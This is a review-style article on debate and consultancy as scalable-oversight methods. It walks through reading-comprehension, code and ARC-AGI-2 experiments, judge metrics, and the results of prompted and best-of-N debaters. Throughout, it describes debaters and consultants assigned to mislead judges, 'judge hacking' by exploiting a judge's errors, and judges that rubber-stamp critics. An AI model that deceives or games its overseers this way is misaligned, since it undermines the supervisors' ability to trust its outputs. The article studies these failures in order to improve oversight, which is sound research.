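# AI Debate Experiments With Prompted Models and With Trained Debaters

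## Debate, consultancy, and prompted versus trained debaters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two copies of a model argue over a question in a zero-sum contest, judged by a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. In most experiments since then, researchers have prompted existing language models to argue, without training them to debate, and measured how often the judge reached the right answer.

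### The oversight problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training adjusts the model until its outputs rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to copy. For others, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip. For a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after reading it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) mentions a graduate-level physics problem, a literature review and a race condition (a timing bug) in code, any of which can be too hard to judge for a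 reviewer who lacks the expertise or time. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

A second model could point out the flaws in an answer, but its criticism can also be wrong in ways the person misses, and so can the reply to that criticism. Debate makes these criticisms and replies into a game between two agents. Both see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names as winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument down to a point that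 the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If both agents play well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question and list ways the claim could fail, including people's habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If the claim holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth at any Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They propose to reach that equilibrium through self-play, in which the model trains against a copy of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did, and each gain in attack forces a gain in defence. Once deployed, the model only has to state its answer, without a debate, because if the method worked, it has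 already learned that false answers lose.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Let the judge be an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only questions that are answerable in polynomial time. If one debater supplies an argument x, H can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, H can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). With polynomially many alternating turns, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half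 must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

This result assumes optimal play. A debater that fails to spot the false half loses a debate it should have won, and the theorem does not cover such debates. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the same point about training, writing that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged against the judge's signal.

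In the 2018 paper's experiment, two agents saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one by taking turns revealing pixels, without using language. The judge classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in debate. The agents were not trained and chose their moves by tree search against a fixed judge.

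### One reading question, argued two ways

To measure this with language models, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They usually rely on information asymmetry, letting the debaters read a text that the judge sees only through the debaters' quotations. Irving and colleagues had already suggested using debaters that know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters that think better.

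The standard source of texts is QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions about short stories. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. A tool marks quotations that exactly match the story, and the judge is told to trust only those. Without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent quotations to support it.

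One of their questions is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. Debater A defends the correct answer, that they prospect for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch. Debater B defends the answer that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Both open with real quotations. A quotes a line about hiking and searching all morning, and B quotes Eddie explaining what happens to uranium atoms inside a reactor. In the second round A points out that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B replies that the hike was also an educational journey, and in the last round falls back on claiming that the timing hardly matters. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence.

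If nobody answered B on the same question, the setup would be consultancy, the baseline that Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. Here the consultant could quote Eddie on uranium atoms, and the quotation would pass the check because the words are in the story. The judge might ask where the conversation took place, but the consultant would choose the next quotation and have every reason to leave out the dinner. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily have found convincing quotes for either side. Something similar happened in one of their real consultancies, where the question was why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that he was using a false name and never quoted a line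 about centuries of travel between star systems. The judge asked whether the man might be an interstellar visitor, got no useful answer, and chose the wrong option with 55% confidence.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used people as debaters, consultants and judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

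### Protocols and roles

Consultancy represents a worst case for RLHF, in which the supervisor hears only one side and cannot verify it. In single consultancy, the basic version, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines. Ensembled consultancy runs one consultancy for each answer and averages the judge's scores. Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of speeches together. It differs from debate only in that neither speaker sees the other's case, so the gap between the two protocols measures how much rebuttal contributes.

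All of these use assigned roles, in which the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. The 2018 proposal did not assign roles, and Irving and colleagues stress that no one in their game has to lie, since both agents may argue for the same thing. Open roles restore some of that freedom. In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and in open debate one debater picks an answer while its opponent takes the other. Kenton and colleagues tested both by reusing transcripts from their assigned-role experiments, so no model actually chose a side before speaking. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer was also the one the model gave when asked directly. In the debates, they treated the debater whose answer matched the model's direct answer as the one that had chosen.

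Open-ended tasks may have no second answer to defend, so instead a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks or assesses it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob critiques it, and Alice then writes a rebuttal.

### Three ways to get a debater

The easiest way to create a debater is to prompt a model. Kenton and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert debater whose goal is to persuade the judge, and give it an answer to defend and a word limit. The model plans in a private section, and the judge reads only the argument.

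In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to the same prompt, and a scoring model keeps the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 samples and a scorer that, like the judge, could not see the story. Kenton and colleagues used four samples and had the debater model choose among them. A larger N applies more optimization pressure toward winning, but the selected response is always one the unmodified model could have written.

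Prompting and selection happen only at inference, so they leave the model's weights unchanged. Training changes the weights in response to verdicts, making winning arguments more likely. Arnesen and colleagues used preference optimization, which shifts a model toward the higher-scoring speech in a pair, while other groups use reinforcement learning with the verdict as the reward. Two comparisons help interpret reinforcement learning runs. The single-player baseline, also called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trains a model on the judge's verdict with no opponent and is the trained counterpart of consultancy. The verifiable-reward ceiling, or RLVR, trains a model on whether its answers are actually correct and gives an approximate upper limit on performance.

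### Measuring debaters and judges

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so researchers make the debaters swap sides and average the two results. To put many debaters on one scale, Khan and colleagues convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

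1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Nobody needs to know the right answer to compute either number, which is why both can serve as targets for optimization.

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the correct answer, so measuring it requires knowing that answer. Debate experiments usually measure it in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. The two copies win equally often however skilled the model is, so researchers have to measure skill in matches against other models. They then plot judge accuracy against debater skill to see whether accuracy rises with skill.

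Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct. Under assigned roles it is uninformative, because the experimenter decides which debater argues for the correct answer. Under open roles it is arguably the most important measure, and it can diverge from judge accuracy. For example, a proposer may get better at mathematics while the judge gets worse at grading it. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that as of 2024, experiments had shown that a supervisor could become more accurate, but researchers wanted to train the models to be more accurate.

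Open roles also make judge accuracy easy to misread. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, open consultants had the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with them would have scored the same percentages. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call such an arrangement OpenTrust. They point out that with a weak judge and a strong, mostly truthful model, it would beat any real protocol on accuracy while providing no oversight.

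The following counts are invented. A proposer submits 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, to two judges.

| | 80 correct answers | 20 wrong answers | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | accepts 80, rejects 0 | accepts 20, rejects 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Judge who discriminates | accepts 60, rejects 20 | accepts 4, rejects 16 | 76% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

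On accuracy the useless judge wins. Macro-F1 exposes it by grading the two kinds of answer separately. For each kind, F1 is 2h / (2h + f + m), where h counts the answers of that kind the judge labelled rightly, m the ones it missed, and f the answers of the other kind it mistook for them. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the plain average. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells at once:

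(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, FN the number of correct answers rejected, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, and FP the number of wrong answers accepted. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge never rejects an answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the coefficient is set to 0 by convention.

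Assigning half the consultants to argue for the wrong answer guards against the same error, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant then scores 50%. The judge's bias toward agreeing still distorts comparisons between debate and consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, and Michael put the figure at about 90% for the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from the judge believing consultants too readily. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the difference between the reward a model gets for arguing for the truth and the reward it gets for arguing for the falsehood. If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for the falsehood, the difference is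 log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, whereas under OpenTrust it is zero.

### From prompted arguments to trained ones

In a prompted experiment, the debaters have not been trained to win over the judge, and they may also be poor liars. Kenton and colleagues used debaters that had all gone through RLHF that favoured honesty, among other qualities. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that judges recognised false answers more easily when AI systems defended them than when people did. Training debaters to win could remove this weakness. It also rewards finding the judge's weak spots, which can lead to judge hacking, where a debater wins more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. But the opponent is learning too, and Arnesen and colleagues expect verdicts to improve as long as skill at refutation keeps pace with skill at argument. Kenton and colleagues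 call their inference-only results a proxy and name training as the immediate next step. It is still an open question whether a judge's performance with untrained debaters predicts its performance with debaters trained to win.

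## Experiments with prompted debaters

### Human speakers and GPT-4

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when the speakers were human. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the presence of an opponent made no measurable difference.

All four conditions used the QuALITY reading task. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater's speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, and consultants had double the allowance because they spoke alone. The judge could comment and ask questions between rounds, and decided when to stop. To discourage endless sessions, the researchers scored judges by

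log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. By this measure they would have done better to toss a coin than to question GPT-4 or a human consultant, even though they usually picked the right answer, because they paid for extra rounds and lost heavily when they were confident and wrong.

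GPT-4 was weak as both a debater and a consultant. In debates, it quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated an earlier quotation, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people. As a consultant, it was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. A consultant that cannot mislead judges makes the consultancy baseline look safer than it is and leaves debate little room to improve on it.

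The researchers inferred a trend from the four accuracy figures. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, which is the desirable pattern if debaters become more skilled. But the trend has only two points, and neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one. The researchers' analysis of the judges' mistakes is better evidence for the trend. In 46% of the mistaken human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Greater skill should make the first kind of mistake rarer and the second more common. It should also help dishonest debaters, and the researchers concede that theirs may have missed the strategies that would beat an honest opponent.

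In earlier experiments with human-written arguments, judges did about as well without the arguments as with them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each answer and 90 seconds with the story. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments and gave judges more time.

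### Weak model judges on nine tasks

Reading tasks with a hidden story leave open whether debate helps a judge reason better or merely delivers text that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate these by testing debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and about five million model calls in all. They turned every question into a choice between one right and one wrong answer. The tasks fall into three groups:

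- Three extractive tasks hide an article from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of the science benchmark GPQA in which the debaters see an expert's explanation of the answer.
- Five closed tasks hide nothing. They cover general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), formal logic (PrOntoQA) and GPQA without the explanation.
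- One multimodal task, MMMU, asks college-level questions about images that everyone can see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants, and four models each served as judge. Debates ran for three rounds, with speeches of up to 150 words. Besides consultancy, there was a baseline in which the judge answered alone. This baseline matters because a supervisor can always ignore the debaters, so a protocol is useful only if listening to them leads to better answers.

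Debate generally gave higher accuracy than consultancy when roles were assigned, on both closed and extractive tasks. The results were much less consistent when debate was compared with the judge answering alone without the article.

| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate against answering alone | Closed tasks: debate against answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
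| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two rows as the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so on closed tasks it had no disadvantage relative to the debaters. The middle rows show one small gain and one null result. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate again made no significant difference. On extractive tasks, all the judges did best when they read the article, so even there debate supplied only part of what the judge was missing. Kenton and colleagues write that debate would have had strong support if it had clearly beaten the unaided judge or matched reading the article, and that it did neither. They also call consultancy a weak baseline, because half the consultants argue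 for a falsehood.

One possible explanation is that judges are not used to weighing two opposed speeches, because developers fine-tune models mostly on answering questions directly. An examination of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong is consistent with this. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Few other changes helped. Showing the judge worked examples did not significantly improve accuracy, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Cutting debates from three rounds to one also had no significant effect, even though the method relies on rebuttal.

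### Letting the speaker choose a side

Kenton and colleagues tested open versions of consultancy and debate, in which the speaker picks its own answer. They found that judges' overall accuracy was higher in consultancy than in debate on extractive tasks, and about the same on closed and multimodal tasks. However, a judge can score well in open consultancy just by agreeing with a consultant who is mostly right.

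The results look different when split by whether the speaker had chosen correctly. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, because an opponent argued against the true answer, but much more accurate when the first debater had chosen wrongly.

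For training, the second effect probably matters more, because rewarding a model's mistakes teaches it to repeat them, while sometimes failing to reward a right answer loses a little of the training signal. But if the speaker is right nine times in ten, a small rise in the share of right answers rejected can outweigh a large fall in the share of wrong answers accepted. Which effect matters more also depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

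### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises with the debaters' skill, which is the closest their experiments come to testing the effect of training. They entered five debaters in a tournament: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Each debate consisted of one opening argument per side, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings. They used the win rates to compute an overall Elo rating for each debater. They then rated each debater as two separate players, one defending right answers and the other defending wrong ones.

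Every debater had a higher rating when defending the truth. In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments, this advantage grew steadily with the debater's overall skill. Here it grew slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings on extractive tasks, where the judge depends on the debaters for information, but barely changed on closed tasks, where the ratings were close together.

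The best-of-4 debater is the most informative entry because it differs from the ordinary Gemini Pro 1.5 debater only in choosing the most persuasive of four drafts. The other comparisons also change the model, so a stronger debater may also have more knowledge. Choosing among four drafts seemed to raise the debater's rating, but in a separate test on full debates, going from one draft to four did not significantly change judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, since selecting the best draft is a low-compute approximation of training. However, choosing among only four drafts optimizes very weakly for persuasiveness, and the debater model made the choice using its own assessment, which may not match the judge's.

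### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results on visible tasks are so uneven. The study tested five pairs of models on problems with answers that a program can check. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

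The stronger model of each pair first wrote a solution as proposer. A second instance of it, the critic, read the solution and stated whether it agreed. Both then wrote arguments for two rounds, without seeing each other's argument for the current round, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the same proposer defended its solution alone. Neither protocol made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, a requirement that had made consultancy easy to beat in earlier work.

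The table combines these results with scores from a post by the same researchers on the forum LessWrong, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correctly judged debates in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Task | Debater / judge | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Macro-F1, debate without rebuttals | Judge checked for itself |
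|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 53% |

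Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and had no measurable effect for the last two. Most of the gain came from wrong answers, where F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for those three pairs, compared with 4 to 7 points on right answers. A lone proposer makes the judge more willing to agree, while a critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. The size of the effect depends partly on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the consultancy score rose.

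Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the unaided judge, which sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's statement as a claim to check instead of summarising it as testimony. To test the first condition, they scored the critic's agreement or disagreement as if it were a verdict. The critic outscored the unaided judge in the three pairs that benefited from debate, matched it in the smaller Qwen pair, and did slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair. Whether the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, a more obvious predictor, did not distinguish the pairs that benefited from those that didn't, because it was better at checking in all five.

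For the second requirement, they reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts, apparently because the presence of a critic made it less likely to check.

The requirement about the critic is close to common sense, since a judge can learn little from a critic that knows no more than it does. The requirement about the judge is harder to establish from these data. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one holds. The figures for checking also come only from correct verdicts, so they leave out the dangerous case, in which the critic is wrong and the judge follows it anyway. In their post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when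 the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must reflect harder problems, because those are the ones critics get wrong. Even so, the researchers conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify. Consistent with this, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's in the pairs that benefited. A judge that largely copies a more accurate critic will look much more accurate itself, as long as the critic is sincere.

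### Why the rebuttals made no difference

In the same experiment, the judge did as well with only the critic's opening statement as with the full debate. For the three pairs that benefited, verdicts with and without the rebuttal rounds agreed on 94% to 99% of problems. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest labelling answers with a shorter procedure of one solution, one independent critique and one verdict.

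This matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that one round was as good as three. In the 2018 argument for debate, the exchange works by narrowing a large dispute to a point the judge can check. If everything useful arrives in the first message, that narrowing is not happening, and the judge is benefiting from a review. Two plausible reasons why later rounds didn't help are that the critic already names the decisive flaw at the outset, at least on problems where one failing input settles the matter, or that untrained models are poor at rebuttal, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Judges of human debates, however, do seem to have needed the later rounds, since a quarter of their mistakes came in debates they had ended after a single round. Elasky and colleagues limit their claim to inference and leave open whether rebuttals are worth having in training.

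In their newer mathematics results, the size of debate's benefit depends on the baseline. On competition problems, the gpt-oss pair scored 0.746 in debate and 0.682 in consultancy, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's solution. The proposer's defence of its own answer had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about the same level. The larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics shrinks from about 15 points over consultancy to 5 over the solution alone. Its gain on code, and both gains on ARC-AGI-2, do not depend on which baseline is used.

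### The dispute over macro-F1

A commenter on the LessWrong post, whom the authors address as Julian and who is evidently Julian Michael, objected that macro-F1 could make debate look better than it is. Balanced verdicts score higher on this measure even when they are random. If half the answers are right and two judges guess without reading anything, a judge who accepts 50% of answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% gets about 0.40. (The comment gives 0.18 for the second judge, which is too low, but it is right that this judge scores worse.) If consultancy merely makes judges accept more answers, debate would score higher without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

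Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and tested it on the larger Qwen pair's code results. The proposer was right 73.7% of the time, and the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates alone accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference between debate and consultancy. They also recomputed the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one. A random judge scores zero whatever its acceptance rate. On this measure, debate's advantage remained significant for all three pairs in the table that had benefited. In plain accuracy, the gains were 7.6 points for the Qwen pair and about 11 for each of the ARC-AGI-2 pairs.

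That answers the statistical objection well. The same commenter raised a harder one, that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, the setting that scalable oversight most needs to test. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol is non-adversarial, since the critic may side with the proposer and has no incentive to mislead anyone. They plan to train models in both this game and the zero-sum version. Their gains so far show how much a weak judge can learn from a sincere, better-informed reviewer, but are little evidence of how the judge would cope with a critic that tried to mislead it. All their critics and judges also came from the same model family, so a critic may have missed the same errors as its judge.

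### Human and model judges on the same debates

Most recent experiments use models in place of human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and model judges with debates written by Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One topic was supersonic aircraft. A person who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The gap between debater and judge came from what each already knew, not from a hidden text.

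The human experiments involved 507 people recruited online, across several protocols. Each person chose a statement, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The improvement from debate was modest, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. The two groups finished only nine points apart. When people answered a question about a related claim instead of the one debated, they were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the data are too limited to settle it. Combining several people's verdicts gave the best result, with the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote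 rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Results were inconsistent when models acted as judges. Five commercial models and Google's small open model Gemma performed as follows with no beliefs planted in their prompts.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
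| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (p < 0.01) |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a similar amount in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false view of the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made little difference to the other commercial models. The judges' behavior is hard to interpret because the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its false view may simply have been following the first instruction.

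The people and the commercial models started from very different positions, which complicates the contrast between people and machines that the paper's title suggests. The people began near chance on topics they knew little about. The commercial models were already right about 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data, so arguments for false statements could overturn many correct answers, while there were few wrong answers to correct. Carro and colleagues also give this explanation. Following Kenton and colleagues, they suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debater and the small open models too far away. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this suggestion well, because it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should be closer to the debater,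 yet it was the one that improved. The experiment shows that a result from one judge is a poor guide to another, since the same debates raised one model's accuracy by more than five points and lowered another's by 25.

### Accuracy on arguments nobody optimized

These studies all estimate a judge's average accuracy after debates in which released models are prompted to argue. The case for debate depends on the judge's accuracy when debaters have been trained to win as often as they can. That accuracy can't be inferred from the prompted experiments without further assumptions.

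The prompted studies differ in how far their debaters go beyond π₀. Human debaters who wanted to win were a partial substitute for trained ones, and Kenton and colleagues' best-of-4 debater was a small step toward a trained one. Carro and colleagues note that their results concern average-case robustness, whereas during training a judge would face whichever false claims are easiest to defend. None of these studies can show a debater becoming more truthful. In Elasky and colleagues' comparison, for example, the proposer generates its answers the same way under both protocols, so only the verdicts on them can improve.

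A(π₀) can describe the quality of the reward only at the first step of training, and only if the training run uses the same judge, prompts and questions. A judge that accepts most wrong answers before training will reward them when training starts. After the first step, the proposer begins to change in response to the judge's mistakes, so accuracy measured before training no longer describes the debates the judge is reading.

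## Experiments that select the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling works because a language model picks each word partly at random, so sixteen drafts of the same speech will differ and some will be more persuasive. If the judge sees only the highest-scoring draft, the debater should win more often than with a single draft. Researchers can then study how the judge responds as debaters get better at winning, without training any models.

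The effect of selecting the best draft depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ and what scores them. Variety comes from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At a temperature near zero, the drafts are almost identical, so selection makes little difference. Selection favours the arguments that the scorer prefers, so it raises the win rate if the scorer's preferences match the judge's, and much of the effort is wasted if they don't. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose among its own four drafts, and judge accuracy did not change significantly. Other researchers have used more drafts, or a scorer more similar to the judge.

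### Persuasive debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues made their scorer resemble the judge as closely as they could. In each round the debater wrote N arguments about the story. The researchers removed the debater's private reasoning, ran the quotations through the checking tool and gave each argument to GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story and had a prompt much like the judge's. GPT-4-Turbo had to answer A or B to show which debater it found more convincing. An argument's score was the logarithm of the probability that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the letter of the debater who wrote it, so a score of zero would mean certainty.

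Both debaters speak at the same time, so the scorer has no opposing speech to set against a draft. Khan and colleagues used a fixed sentence in its place, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In one of their examples, two drafts about a narrator's attitude to a man posing as an alien scored −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.3%. Both are close to certainty, presumably because the placeholder contains no argument. Selection still works because it needs only the order of the scores, but it picks the speech that looks best unopposed and does not penalize a draft for leaving itself open to an obvious reply. The scorer did see the earlier rounds, so the second and third speeches at least had to fit a real exchange.

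Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can read the story writes N critiques of the debater's argument, a scorer picks the one most likely to help, and the debater rewrites its argument in response. This made debaters more persuasive than plain prompting did, but less so than best-of-N. It also made them concede more often, because a critic reviewing the case for a wrong answer may ask for evidence that the story does not contain. Concessions inflate judge accuracy. If every debater with the wrong answer conceded, the judge would score 100%, but the result would show nothing about debate. Khan and colleagues therefore advise optimizing debaters for Elo rating rather than judge accuracy.

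The researchers entered twenty debaters in a tournament: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5 and one of Claude 1.3. The versions used between one and 32 drafts, and some also used critiques. Over four rounds, each debater faced opponents with similar records and argued both sides of 291 questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The researchers converted the win rates to Elo ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and measured how often the judge was right.

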